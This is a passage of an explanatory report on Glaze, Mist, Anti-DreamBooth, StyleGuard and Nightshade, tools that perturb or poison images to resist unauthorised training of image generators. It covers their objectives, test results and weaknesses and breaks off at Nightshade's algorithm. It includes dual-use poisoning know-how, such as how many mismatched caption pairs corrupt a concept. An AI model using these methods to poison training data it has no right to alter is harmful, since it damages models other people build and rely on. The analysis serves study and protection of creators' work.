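# Nightshade and other tools that poison or perturb data against unauthorised AI training: how they work and whether they are effective

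## How image generators learn from scraped pictures, and what a protective tool tries to change

Artists, photographers, writers and website owners sometimes alter their work before they publish it, so that an AI model trained on it without their consent learns it badly or is damaged. The alteration is usually a protective perturbation, a small, computed change to an image or text that people should barely notice. Researchers call it data poisoning when the altered samples are meant to change how the trained model behaves. The two best-known tools are Glaze, which hides an artist's style, and Nightshade, which makes an image generator confuse one concept with another.

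Owners have few other ways to refuse. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, point out that opt-out lists and the do-not-crawl requests in a website's robots.txt file are voluntary, and that an owner cannot reliably find out whether a company ignored them. Lawsuits and regulation respond after the misuse, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, observe, while the owner controls a picture only until its release. In what follows, the protector is the person who alters their own data before publishing it, and the trainer is whoever trains a model on that data, from one hobbyist to a large company. (Research papers call the protector the attacker or the defender by turns.)

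### From web page to training set

An image generator learns from pairs of pictures and texts that describe them. The text originally came from alt-text, the description in a web page's code for screen readers and search engines. For *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) assembled 5.85 billion such pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They discarded texts under five characters and image files under five kilobytes. They then scored the remaining pairs with CLIP, two neural networks from OpenAI that turn pictures and texts into lists of numbers, so that a picture's numbers are close to those of a text that describes it. They removed English pairs with a similarity below 0.28 and pairs in other languages below 0.26. This filter eliminated about 90% of some 50 billion images. Stable Diffusion, the family of open generators used to test most protective tools,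 learned from subsets of LAION-5B.

Newer pipelines discard a larger share of what they collect. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) kept 103.8 million of 2.9 billion pairs after removing small pictures, pictures that a scoring model rated unattractive, unsafe material, near-duplicates, watermarked images and anything from a list of stock-photo sites. It kept 46.3 million of the 2.1 billion English pairs taken from LAION-5B, or about one in 45. *Mage-Flow* (Microsoft's Mage Team, 2026) kept 1.3 billion of roughly 10 billion. Most scraped pictures, altered or not, therefore never reach the model, although polished artwork probably fares better than average when a filter favours attractive images.

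Trainers have also largely stopped relying on alt-text. Both of these teams used vision-language models, which write descriptions of pictures, to produce new captions for the images they kept. The pipeline in *LLaDA-Image* (2026) captions each picture from its content alone, then uses a model to check the captions against the pictures and delete those that mention things the picture does not contain. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of recent generators, describes this kind of recaptioning as the industry standard. Words placed beside a picture may therefore never reach the model, so an alteration meant to last has to be made to the pixels.

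### One picture through a training step

Most of these generators are latent diffusion models, a design that *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced. In these models, an autoencoder compresses pictures and expands them again, a denoiser learns to remove noise from the compressed form, and a text encoder turns a caption into numbers that steer the denoiser.

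A 512-by-512-pixel photograph captioned "a dog running in snow" consists of 786,432 numbers, with three colour values per pixel. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, typically shrinks each side by a factor of eight, which leaves a 64-by-64 grid called the latent, written z. The denoiser learns about the dog in the photograph only from z. Developers train the autoencoder once, beforehand, and can reuse it for many models.

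The training program now draws a grid of random noise, ε, and a random time t between 0 and 1, and blends the two grids. In the form that *Mage-Flow* and other recent models use, the blend is

z_t = (1 − t)·z + t·ε

so at t = 0.3 it is seven parts picture to three parts noise. Rombach and colleagues used a different noise schedule to the same end. The denoiser receives the blend, the value of t and the encoded caption, and has to work out what the noise was. The caption enters through a mechanism called cross-attention: each position in the grid compares itself with each word and takes most from the words that fit it best. In this way the word "snow" comes to bear on the white ground and "dog" on the animal. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the squared error of the denoiser's guess:

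L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

Here ε_θ is the denoiser with its adjustable weights θ, τ(y) is the encoded caption, and E is the average over many pictures, times and draws of noise. The program shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, then moves on to the next picture. The logic is the same in *Mage-Flow*, whose denoiser predicts the difference z − ε instead of the noise alone, and in newer denoisers, which are transformers rather than the convolutional network, called a U-Net, that Stable Diffusion began with. To make a new picture, the finished model starts from pure noise and a prompt, removes noise over a series of steps, and passes the result through the decoder, the second half of the autoencoder.

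A protective tool can target either the encoder or the denoiser. To target the encoder, it makes a faint change to the dog photograph so that the encoder produces a latent resembling a cat's, and the denoiser then learns from the wrong latent. To target the denoiser, it looks for changes to the image that make the denoiser's error large, so that the weight updates fit the perturbation instead of the subject. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) places Glaze and a similar tool, Mist, in the first group and Anti-DreamBooth, first made to protect faces, in the second.

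The encoder appears to be easier to attack than the denoiser, even for tools of the second kind, because a change in the pixels has to pass through the encoder to reach the denoiser. In small-scale experiments, *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) adapted Anti-DreamBooth's method to alter the latents directly, bypassing the encoder, and the attack became much weaker. The blending step also weakens protection. *VOID* (2026) traced protective signals in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that they decay as noise is added.

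### Pre-training, continued training and fine-tuning

All three kinds of training repeat the step above, but they use different numbers of pictures, so the share that one person using a protective tool could have altered also differs.

| Kind of training | Typical number of pictures | What a protector could have altered |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training: a new model from scratch | Hundreds of millions to billions | A trace: 100 pictures among 1.2 billion are one in 12 million |
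| Continued training: a finished model updated on new data | Usually millions, in some tests 100,000 | Very little: 100 pictures among 100,000 are one in 1,000 |
| Fine-tuning: a finished model adapted to one artist or person | About 4 to 20 | Up to all of them |

The 1.2 billion figure is for the first pre-training stage of *Mage-Flow*, which then moved to cleaner subsets of 600 million and 300 million. *Visual Generation in the New Era* says continued training typically uses millions rather than billions, but the term is used loosely. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) used about 374 million examples, 48 million of them synthetic, in what it calls mid-training. Shan and colleagues updated their models on 100,000 pairs when they tested Nightshade, which is small by comparison. They argue that the total size of the dataset matters less than how many pictures show the targeted concept.

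"Fine-tuning" is also ambiguous. Companies use the word for a late refinement stage, which used 150 million pictures in *Mage-Flow*. For a protector's purposes, that stage belongs with continued training. Fine-tuning for style mimicry, the making of new images in one artist's style, uses far fewer images. Hönig and colleagues used 18 per artist and assumed that the artist had protected every image available online.

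That assumption favours the tools. An artist with years of unprotected work already on the web cannot meet it, and a few clean pictures help the trainer a lot. *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation* (2026) measured the effect for WaveGuard, a tool that protects a generator's outputs rather than artists' own works. When all ten training images per artist were clean, the imitation scored 0.844 for similarity of style. The score barely fell, to 0.816, when two of the ten were protected, and fell to 0.664 when five were.

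### Perturbations, budgets and transfer

Protective tools rest on a discovery about neural networks that Zhang and colleagues trace to work by Christian Szegedy and others. For almost any input x there is a change δ, too faint for a person to see, such that the network's output for x + δ differs from its output for x. The name for such a change is an adversarial perturbation. Finding one resembles training turned around: the program holds the model's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels, step by step, towards a chosen effect. A common form of the problem is

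minimise over δ: D(F(x + δ), F(x_target)), subject to size(δ) ≤ p

F is the feature extractor, the part of the model that turns a picture into the numbers the rest of the model uses. In a latent diffusion model, this is the encoder. D measures the distance between two sets of those numbers. The target is a picture of a different subject, and p, the perturbation budget, limits how much the altered picture may differ from the original.

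A tool's budget, the most it may change an image, can be set in two ways. The first caps the change to each colour value. Under a budget of 12/255, no value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may move by more than 12. The second caps LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, computed from a neural network's features, where zero means no difference. Nightshade's tests capped LPIPS at 0.07. A cap on colour values does not correspond to a fixed LPIPS score. In *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, Park, Kang and Ahn (2026) gave nine existing tools the same budget of 12/255, and the LPIPS of the results ranged from 0.174 to 0.240 on photographs of faces and from 0.094 to 0.165 on artworks.

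The strength of the protection depends heavily on the budget. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on protected photographs, four per person, and scored how well the generated images reproduced the person's face. Without protection the score was 0.406. With their own optimisation method it was 0.405 at a budget of 2/255, 0.338 at 4/255, 0.134 at 8/255 and 0.069 at 12/255. The smallest budget had almost no effect, and larger ones protected better but changed the photographs more visibly. Such visible changes may be a serious drawback for an illustrator who works in flat, clean colour.

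The protector rarely knows which model the trainer will use. The tool therefore computes the perturbation on a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the real one, and relies on transfer, meaning that the effect carries over. Park and colleagues made protections on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and repeated the fine-tuning on two other models (a lower score means better protection):

| Protection made on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Fine-tuned: SD 1.5 | Fine-tuned: SD 2.1 | Fine-tuned: SDXL |
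|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.454 | 0.662 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.308 | 0.338 | 0.693 |
| Park and colleagues' new method | 0.070 | 0.076 | 0.461 |

On SDXL, a larger model from the same family, Anti-DreamBooth and the four other older tools in the comparison did no better than no protection. SDXL has a different autoencoder, text encoders and denoiser, so perturbations designed for the older model's latents no longer act on the features they were designed for.

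Protections computed on one model sometimes work on others. *Location Matters* (2026) reports a face protection, computed on Stable Diffusion 2.1, that also works on 1.5 and SDXL. Shan and colleagues, who studied poisoning rather than protection, found that attacks using 200 Nightshade samples made with one model still succeeded 72% to 90% of the time on another, including SDXL. *RAPID* (2026), which protects the outputs of commercial image services, found that protection computed on a single autoencoder had limited transfer when the trainer's autoencoder came from a distant family. Transfer was much broader when the protection was computed on several autoencoders together. Such differences are now common. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era*, several unrelated autoencoders are in use across current models, some models use none, and the makers of the leading closed systems publish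 almost nothing about how they built them. A result on Stable Diffusion 1.5 or 2.1 is therefore weak evidence about a 2026 generator.

### Clean-label and dirty-label poison

Suppose a protector wants a generator to draw cats when someone asks for dogs. The crude way is to publish photographs of cats with the word "dog" in the alt-text. This is called dirty-label poison, and anyone who compares the picture with the text can see the mismatch. Clean-label poison is a photograph of a dog, labelled as a dog, with a perturbation that moves its features towards those of a cat, so the picture and caption still match to a person.

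A filter that scores how well a caption matches its picture, such as the CLIP threshold used to build LAION-5B, works against dirty-label images, which have the wrong captions. Recaptioning goes further by replacing those captions with correct ones. Neither step is aimed at clean-label images, whose captions are already correct. Tools such as Glaze produce clean-label images by default, because an artist who wants to hide a style has no reason to misdescribe the picture.

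### What CLIP and FID scores measure

Tests of these tools rely on two automatic scores. The CLIP score, or alignment score, uses the CLIP networks to measure how closely a generated image matches its prompt. CLIP can also classify an image by picking the label closest to it. The main Nightshade measure, attack success rate, is the share of generated images that fail to show the requested concept, as determined by CLIP in one version and by human raters in another. Under the CLIP version, up to 8% of images from unpoisoned models already count as failures.

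FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares a set of generated images with a set of real pictures. It extracts features from both sets and measures how far apart they are in their averages and spread. A lower score is better. Shan and colleagues report that an unpoisoned SDXL scored 0.33 for alignment and 15.0 for FID, a much weaker generator from 2017 scored 0.26 and 35.5, and pure random noise scored 0.20 and 49.4. The full range from a good generator to random noise is therefore 0.13 on the alignment scale. FID values from different papers can't be compared directly. Park and colleagues report 136.9 for unprotected artworks, in a test with a handful of images per artist, but that figure can't be used to judge their model against the SDXL above.

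Neither score measures whether a viewer would take the imitation for the artist's own work, which is what an artist most wants to know. Hönig and colleagues considered automatic measures too unreliable for style, so they used only human judgements.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

One aim is to stop a model from learning the style or face in particular images. The protector succeeds if imitations come out badly, even if the model draws everything else perfectly. In this case, the imitator fine-tunes the model on a small set of images, most of which the protector has altered.

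Damaging the model for everyone who uses it is a different goal, and achieving it does not hide anyone's style. The altered pictures have to get through the filters into pre-training or continued training, and a few of them must outweigh many clean ones. A tool built to hide a style does not do this well. When Shan and colleagues used Glaze's perturbations to corrupt a concept in a base model, they needed 800 samples, about as many as with plain mislabelled pictures.

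Finally, deterrence means making unlicensed scraping costly enough that trainers respect opt-outs or pay for licences, and Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as a tool for this. Nightshade can serve this purpose even when trainers detect it, because a trainer who filters out the poisoned pictures is keeping the owner's work out of training, as the owner asked. The argument weakens if the trainer can clean the pictures cheaply and use them anyway. It is also a claim about how companies behave, which can't be tested by scoring generated images.

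Tools such as PhotoGuard have a fourth aim, which is to make an already trained model edit a protected photograph badly. They do not address training. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) tested PhotoGuard on Stable Diffusion's editing models.

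## Perturbations that hide an artist's style: Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth

With about 20 pictures by one artist and a cheap graphics card, an imitator can fine-tune an open image generator to mimic that artist's style in under 20 minutes. The University of Chicago laboratory that also made Nightshade released Glaze, a free application designed to prevent this, in March 2023. By June, artists had downloaded it more than 740,000 times. In *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) describe the method and the surveys of artists used to measure its success rates.

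### How Glaze moves a picture towards another style

Shan and colleagues first tried three older cloaking tools on paintings. Only 41.0% of the artists who judged the best of them, Fawkes, which hides faces from recognition software, rated it successful. They explain this by the fact that a face-recognition model keeps little besides identity, while the encoder of an image generator has to keep almost everything, including objects, positions, colours and style. A perturbation that alters all of these features at once uses most of the change it is allowed to make to the image on things the artist doesn't need to hide. Nobody has a formula that separates style from the other features, so Glaze uses examples to isolate it, in three steps.

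To protect an artist's picture, Glaze first chooses a target style. It averages the features of the artist's pictures, and of pictures in each candidate style (1,119 styles in the tests), then measures the distance between the artist's average and each candidate's. It picks a style at random from those between the 50th and 75th percentile of distance. A style too close to the artist's own would protect badly, because imitations would still look much like the artist's work.

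Next, Glaze makes a restyled copy. An existing style-transfer model, in practice Stable Diffusion itself, repaints the harbour as, say, an oil painting by Van Gogh, with the boats and the quay where they were. The artist never publishes this copy. It serves only as a target for the last step, in which Glaze adjusts the pixels of the original watercolour to solve

minimise over δ: ‖Φ(Ω(x, T)) − Φ(x + δ)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

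Here x is the original, δ the perturbation, T the target style, Ω(x, T) the restyled copy and Φ the feature extractor. The first term is the squared distance between the features of the copy and those of the altered original. Both pictures show the same harbour, so most of that distance comes from style, and the optimiser mainly changes the features related to style.

The second term keeps the picture looking the same. It is zero while the visible difference, measured by LPIPS, is below the budget p. Above p, it grows in proportion to the excess, at a rate set by α. This makes p a soft limit, which the optimiser can exceed slightly if the gain in the first term is large enough. Shan and colleagues set p at 0.05 and ran 500 optimisation steps per picture.

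A model fine-tuned on such pictures should associate the artist's name with a blend of the two styles. Shan and colleagues argue that even a partial shift is useful. A face classifier may still return the right name when its features are slightly distorted, but a generator's output varies continuously with its features, so some of the distortion appears in every imitation.

### How artists judged the imitations

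The original tests covered four living artists, who each supplied 26 to 34 unpublished pieces, and 195 historical artists from WikiArt, an online collection of paintings. For each artist, the team fine-tuned an image generator on 80% of the pictures and used it to generate new ones from captions of the rest. One survey drew 1,156 participants from the art community, and 151 of them also took a longer one. Participants saw four originals beside four imitations and rated the protection on a five-point scale. The success rate is the share who chose "successful" or "very successful".

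With Stable Diffusion 2.1, that share was 94.3% for the living artists and 93.3% for the historical ones, compared with 4.6% and 4.2% without protection. An automatic check gave a similar result, with the artist's own genre missing from CLIP's top three predictions for about 96% of the imitations. The ratings stayed above 90% when the protector and the imitator used different feature extractors, and were about 92% on Scenario.gg, a commercial service whose model the team could not inspect.

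These figures are high, but they count two different outcomes as success, because raters failed an imitation if it had the wrong style or was simply a bad picture. Poor picture quality may be easier for an imitator to fix than the wrong style. The participants were also recruited through artists' own networks, and 97% of those surveyed expected AI mimicry to reduce job security for some artists, so they were hardly neutral. Still, their expertise is the best available for judging whether an imitation captures a particular person's style.

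When Shan and colleagues also added noise to the protected pictures, compressed them and tried to restore their quality, the success rate stayed above 85%. Later independent tests by Hönig and colleagues gave a much less favourable result. Zhang and colleagues find the same weakness across research on protective perturbations, where most evaluations assume an opponent who does little or nothing to adapt.

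### AdvDM: raising the denoiser's error

Instead of steering features towards a chosen style, a tool can try to make the picture hard for the denoiser to learn. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, took this route with AdvDM, which uses the generator's own training loss:

maximise over δ: E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t)‖², with no colour value changing by more than p

Here z_t is the noisy latent of the altered picture x + δ, and the weights θ stay fixed. At each of 40 steps, AdvDM draws a random time and random noise, works out whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the error, and moves the value by 1/255 in that direction. It limits the total change to each value to 8/255.

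The theory behind AdvDM is that a model assigns a low probability to a picture with a high loss and extracts the wrong features from it. But the loss is only an upper bound on the negative logarithm of that probability. Raising the loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the probability falls, so the case for AdvDM rests on experiments.

Most of the experiments used photographs. Liang and colleagues imitated them through textual inversion, which leaves the generator's weights unchanged and learns a new "word", a list of numbers standing for the subject. They scored the output by FID and by precision, the share of generated images that fall close to the real ones in feature space. On aeroplanes, the default budget of 8/255 raised FID from 54 to 186 and cut precision from 0.659 to 0.037. A budget of 2/255 left FID unchanged. For art, they took 20 paintings by each of ten WikiArt artists and showed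 the imitations side by side. The styles differed visibly, but they reported no scores and used no panel of judges. This is much weaker evidence about style than the Glaze surveys.

### Mist: adding the encoder

Textual inversion is a convenient opponent for AdvDM, because the model under attack stays fixed. DreamBooth, the more powerful method, fine-tunes the generator itself on a few pictures and ties them to a rare made-up word. The denoiser then changes while it learns, and a perturbation computed against the old weights may lose its grip. Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, responded by adding a second term:

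maximise over δ: w · E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t)‖² − ‖𝓔(y) − 𝓔(x + δ)‖

The first term is AdvDM's loss, weighted by w. In the second, 𝓔 is the encoder and y is a target image, by default a dense pattern of the word "MIST". Because of the minus sign, maximising the expression shrinks the distance between the encoder's outputs for the painting and the pattern. Liang and Wu expect this to survive DreamBooth because the encoder compresses the picture heavily, which an attack can exploit, and because people who fine-tune a generator almost never retrain its encoder. Glaze also relies on the encoder, but its target is a restyled copy of each work rather than the same pattern for every picture.

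They compared the modes on Van Gogh paintings with a budget of 17/255, about twice AdvDM's. The table gives the precision of the imitations, so lower numbers mean stronger protection. "Cropped" means the imitator trimmed 64 pixels from each edge and then enlarged the picture.

| What the perturbation targets | Textual inversion | Textual inversion, cropped | DreamBooth | DreamBooth, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
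| No protection | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Denoiser only | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Encoder only | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Both, default weight | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

The denoiser term is very effective against textual inversion but much weaker against DreamBooth, where a simple crop removes its effect. The combined version, which is the default setting, does best against DreamBooth on uncropped pictures. However, it is the weakest of the three against textual inversion on uncropped pictures, and after a crop it does worse against DreamBooth than the encoder term alone. Liang and Wu suspect that the two goals partly interfere with each other.

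The choice of target also affected how well the protection survived cropping. With a plain black image as the target, cropping raised precision from 0.28 to 0.84, nearly the unprotected level. With the "MIST" pattern, precision after cropping was only 0.58. All these results come from 50 generated images per setting and a single, very famous painter, whose work Stable Diffusion had already learned.

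### Anti-DreamBooth: training the opponent along the way

*Anti-DreamBooth* has a different victim in mind, a person whose photographs someone uses to generate fake pictures of them. Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, state the problem in two linked parts:

maximise over δ: L(θ*, x), where θ* = the weights that DreamBooth reaches by training on x + δ

L is again the denoiser's error, here on the clean photograph x. The protector wants a perturbation that leaves the fine-tuned model bad at reconstructing the real person. The weights θ* depend on the perturbation, because the imitator will train on the perturbed photographs, and the best perturbation depends on those weights. Solving this exactly would require a complete fine-tuning run for every small change to the pixels.

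Le and colleagues alternate between updating the perturbation and training the surrogate model used to compute it. In each round, they copy the current surrogate, train the copy briefly on clean photographs, and change the pixels to raise the copy's error. They then train the surrogate itself on the newly perturbed photographs. This keeps the surrogate close to what an imitator's model would look like at that stage, because the imitator holds only perturbed pictures. Fine-tuning the surrogate once on clean photographs would be simpler, but the result would represent a model that the imitator will never have.

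The researchers tested both surrogates on 50 people from each of two face collections, using four protected photographs per person and Stable Diffusion 2.1. On VGGFace2, a face detector found no face in 7% of the images generated after training on unprotected photographs. That rose to 56% with the fixed surrogate and 63% with the alternating one. Similarity to the real person, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, fell from 0.63 to 0.33 with either. On CelebA-HQ, protection was weaker and the fixed surrogate did slightly better, so the benefit of alternating is smaller than the argument for it suggests.

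Forty people also judged six images per model. With protection, the average number they accepted as good quality fell from 4.72 to 0.42, and the average number in which they recognised the right person fell from 3.70 to 1.16.

When Le and colleagues also tried giving their method a target image, it provided almost no protection. The detector failed on 7% of images, the same rate as for unprotected images. Glaze and Mist both depend on targets, but they apply them at the encoder, which fine-tuning does not change. Le and colleagues did not test their method on art, but later researchers adapted it to paintings, and it became a standard comparison for style protection.

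### When only some of the pictures carry protection

Since few people can protect everything, Le and colleagues also measured what happens when an imitator mixes clean photographs with protected ones, keeping the total at four:

| Protected photographs out of four | Similarity to the person | Images with no detectable face |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 29% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 8% |
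| 0 | 0.63 | 7% |

One clean photograph removes a third of the effect on similarity, and protecting only one photograph has almost no effect. The results were far more hopeful in Glaze's own test, where 87.2% of raters still called the protection successful when artists had cloaked only a quarter of the pictures in the imitator's training set.

Among other differences between the two experiments, Anti-DreamBooth's used four pictures of faces and automatic scores, while Glaze's used more than twenty paintings and human ratings. The gap in results may also arise because Glaze pushes all of an artist's pictures towards the same target style, so that even a minority of protected pictures pulls the model in one direction, whereas perturbations without a target may pull in different directions and cancel out. Still, the WaveGuard results on partly protected sets resemble Anti-DreamBooth's, with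 two protected images in ten making little difference. Glaze's 87.2% is the exception among the three, and it would need to be independently replicated before artists could safely rely on it.

Shan and colleagues also asked artists how fast their portfolios grow. Just over 40% of those with work online expected their online portfolio to grow by more than 25% within a year. If an artist whose portfolio grew by exactly 25% cloaked every new piece, 20% of the total would be protected after a year, slightly less than the smallest share in the test. More than 81% of artists said their style had changed over their career, and half of these were less worried about the theft of an old style. The researchers concede that an imitator can still copy an established artist with a settled style by using older, uncloaked work.

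### StyleGuard and the search for sturdier protection

The first generation's perturbations don't carry over to other models, and an imitator can remove them. Newer tools mostly try to fix these two faults. *StyleGuard* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps Anti-DreamBooth's alternating scheme and denoiser loss and adds two terms.

StyleGuard's first new term targets style. Earlier research on style transfer found that the averages and spreads of a network's features across a whole picture capture much of the picture's style, whatever it shows. StyleGuard moves these statistics away from those of the original and towards those of a picture from a different art movement. It does this on several encoders at once, which is meant to help the perturbation affect models that were not used to make it. Mist matches latents position by position, which Li and colleagues consider more fragile because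 cropping or rescaling shifts every position.

The second term is meant to counter purification, which processes a protected picture to remove its perturbation. Because many purifiers are themselves diffusion models, StyleGuard also raises the denoising error of a set of purifiers and upscalers, so that purification might amplify the perturbation instead of removing it.

In the main test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned with DreamBooth on ten paintings by each of 40 WikiArt artists, and gave most tools a perturbation budget of 8/255. Before any purification, every tool reduced precision from 0.60 to 0.15 or below. After purification with an upscaler that was not used in StyleGuard's optimisation, precision was 0.45 for Mist, 0.50 for Anti-DreamBooth and 0.60 for Glaze, the same as with no protection, while StyleGuard stayed at 0.00.

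Three problems weaken the evidence for that lead. Li and colleagues had no access to Glaze's original code, so the comparison used a reconstruction based on the published description. The human check used only five annotators and ten pairs of images per condition. The paper's separate table for textual inversion is best set aside, because its figures for Mist, Anti-DreamBooth and two other tools on unprocessed images match, to two decimal places, the figures Liang and Wu had already published for four settings of Mist.

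According to the paper, StyleGuard is also weaker against commercial upscalers and against LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices instead of the whole network. The weakness against LoRA is serious because a casual imitator has good reason to prefer that method. In the paper's set-up, LoRA took four minutes, while full fine-tuning took twenty.

A larger comparison suggests that protections still don't reliably survive purification. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods on 300 artworks, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 with LoRA on one artwork at a time. The methods included AdvDM and StyleGuard, but not Glaze or Mist. A work counted as protected if the imitation was at least as poor as a threshold set by five raters, where about half the generated images had lost the style or become unusable. After strong purification,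 the best single method protected only about half of the works, even at a perturbation budget of 18/255. That is more than twice the budget at which Li and colleagues reported near-perfect resistance, although the imitators in the two tests trained in different ways.

### How visible the protection is, and on which pictures

More than 92% of the surveyed artists said they would post a cloaked picture in place of the original at Glaze's standard budget of 0.05. Lowering the budget to 0.03 raised this only to 94.3%. At 0.2, where anyone can see the change, 32.8% were still willing, and some said that losing their style would be worse. Over 80% of artists said they already used watermarks or reduced resolution online, which damage a picture more. Raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.2 increased the success rate, as judged by raters, only from 93.3% to 96.1%.

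The denoiser tools tend to leave more visible marks. Anti-DreamBooth's default setting produced an average LPIPS of 0.21 on faces, about the level that two-thirds of Glaze's artists would not accept, and at an LPIPS of 0.01 it gave almost no protection. Mist's encoder term leaves something like a watermark in the background, which resembles its target pattern. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) also describes Mist's artefacts as more noticeable than Glaze's, especially at high strength, and notes that Mist has been tested less with users.

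Average results hide large differences between artworks. Brushwork and texture conceal a perturbation that would stand out against a clear sky or the flat colour of a comic, so two artists who use the same setting can get very different results. The protection varies just as much. Kang and colleagues found that, with the same method and strength, protection varied 1.6 to 1.9 times as much between artworks as between repeated training runs on a single artwork. The variation persisted when they compared works with equally visible perturbations. A work that one method protected badly tended to do badly under the others too, which suggests that something in the picture itself affects the protection.

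An artist who trusts a tool's average can therefore be badly misled. When all works were perturbed with the same method and strength, at an average LPIPS of 0.15, 17.8% of them fell short of the raters' threshold on one of the study's measures of style. Among the hardest quarter of the works, the figure was 48.4%.

Kang and colleagues propose a remedy called PATINA, which applies a short trial perturbation to a picture, uses the result to predict how each available method and strength would perform, and picks the weakest that should suffice. This cut the failures to 3.8% overall and 3.0% among the hardest works. To protect 90% of the artworks, PATINA needed about half as much visible change as a uniform setting (an LPIPS of 0.110 against 0.225). The benefit was smaller when the imitator trained on four or five works by one artist. Protection still failed for 14.8% of these portfolios, compared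 with 25.4% under a uniform setting. PATINA also warns the artist when no setting is likely to work, and it did so for 48% of the works when the imitator purified the pictures first.

### Computing cost and current versions

All these tools optimise each picture or small set separately, and the more of the imitator's process they simulate, the longer they take.

| Tool | Reported time | Hardware | Reported by |
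|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 6 seconds per image | One RTX A4000 graphics card | Liang and colleagues |
| Glaze | 1.2 minutes per image | One Titan RTX graphics card | Shan and colleagues |
| Glaze | 7.3 minutes per image | Intel i7 processor, no graphics card | Shan and colleagues |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 5 minutes per run | One A100 data-centre card | Le and colleagues |
| StyleGuard | About 20 minutes per image | Eight RTX 3090 graphics cards | Li and colleagues |

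Glaze is the only one of the four with a reported time on an ordinary processor. It takes 7.3 minutes per picture, so a portfolio of 200 would take about 24 hours, which is tedious but feasible. StyleGuard would need nearly three days for the same portfolio, on equipment that few illustrators own. FastProtect, a method from 2025, reduces the computation by preparing a set of perturbations in advance and adapting them to each new picture, according to *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026). Impasto, published in 2026 by some of FastProtect's developers, adjusts the perturbation to each artwork using a map of where changes are visible and an estimate of how hard the work is to protect.

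In November 2026 Glaze's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, offered version 2.2 for Windows, which adds support for Nvidia's 50-series graphics cards. Version 2.1 had already changed the software to resist a new attack. The page also links to WebGlaze, an online version created after requests from artists without a suitable computer. The success rates above 90% come from tests of the 2023 method, not of version 2.2.

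## Nightshade: making a generator confuse one concept with another

Nightshade is meant to spoil the base model, the general-purpose generator that a company trains on scraped pictures and offers to everyone, whereas Glaze targets the private model that an imitator fine-tunes on one artist's pictures. The University of Chicago laboratory behind Glaze described Nightshade in October 2023 and released it as an application in January 2024. NSCAD Library's *Nightshade App* quotes an example of the intended effect from the developers' website, in which a request for a cow flying in space produces a handbag floating in space.

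The protector is in a much weaker position with Nightshade than with Glaze, because they cannot alter the training program or see the many ordinary pictures that the poison has to overcome. *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem* (Shan, 2025) explains that the damage must also appear in response to everyday prompts. A backdoor attack, by contrast, plants a hidden trigger phrase and leaves the model's normal behaviour unchanged.

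### Concept sparsity

Research on image classifiers had suggested that poison must approach 20% of a training set to work. For a generator trained on 600 million pictures, that would mean 120 million poisoned ones. Shan and colleagues reject this calculation because the poison competes only with the pictures from which the model learns the targeted word. Most words have few such pictures, a property Shan and colleagues call concept sparsity.

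The Nightshade paper counts how often individual concepts appear in LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION-5B with 600 million image-caption pairs that developers often use for training. About 0.1% of the captions mention "dog", or some 600,000, and 0.04% mention "fantasy", or 240,000. More than 92% of the nouns are rarer than "fantasy". Pictures captioned "puppy" also affect what a model draws for "dog", so a second count includes related words. Even then, over 92% of concepts each account for less than 0.2% of the pairs.

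Sparsity helps the protector less than some descriptions suggest. In the dissertation, Shan puts the number of training samples per concept "on the order of thousands". That fits rare words and smaller datasets, but "dog" has hundreds of thousands of samples in LAION-Aesthetic. For such a word, sparsity cuts the number of pictures to overcome by a factor of about a thousand, but the number is still large.

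### The dirty-label baseline

Shan and colleagues first tried simple dirty-label poison, pairing captions that mention a target concept with pictures of an unrelated one. They did this for 121 target concepts, of which 91 were everyday objects and 30 were art styles.

The attack worked when there were enough mismatched pairs. On a model trained from scratch on one million pairs, 500 mismatched pairs per concept made 77% of the generated images wrong according to CLIP and 82% according to human raters. With 1,000 pairs, the figures were 92% and 98%. Pre-trained models were harder to poison and needed about 750 pairs for a success rate of 85%. In the sample images from SDXL, the effect is visible at 1,000 pairs but not at 500.

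This baseline involves no perturbation, so it shows that a generator can learn a wrong association from a modest number of wrong examples, however they are made. Its weakness is that the captions visibly don't match the images. Shawn Shan, the lead author, said in an interview with Keegan (2023), *Meet Nightshade*, that such pairs are fairly easy to remove. Nightshade is meant to get the same effect from fewer samples, with captions that look right.

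### The algorithm in three steps

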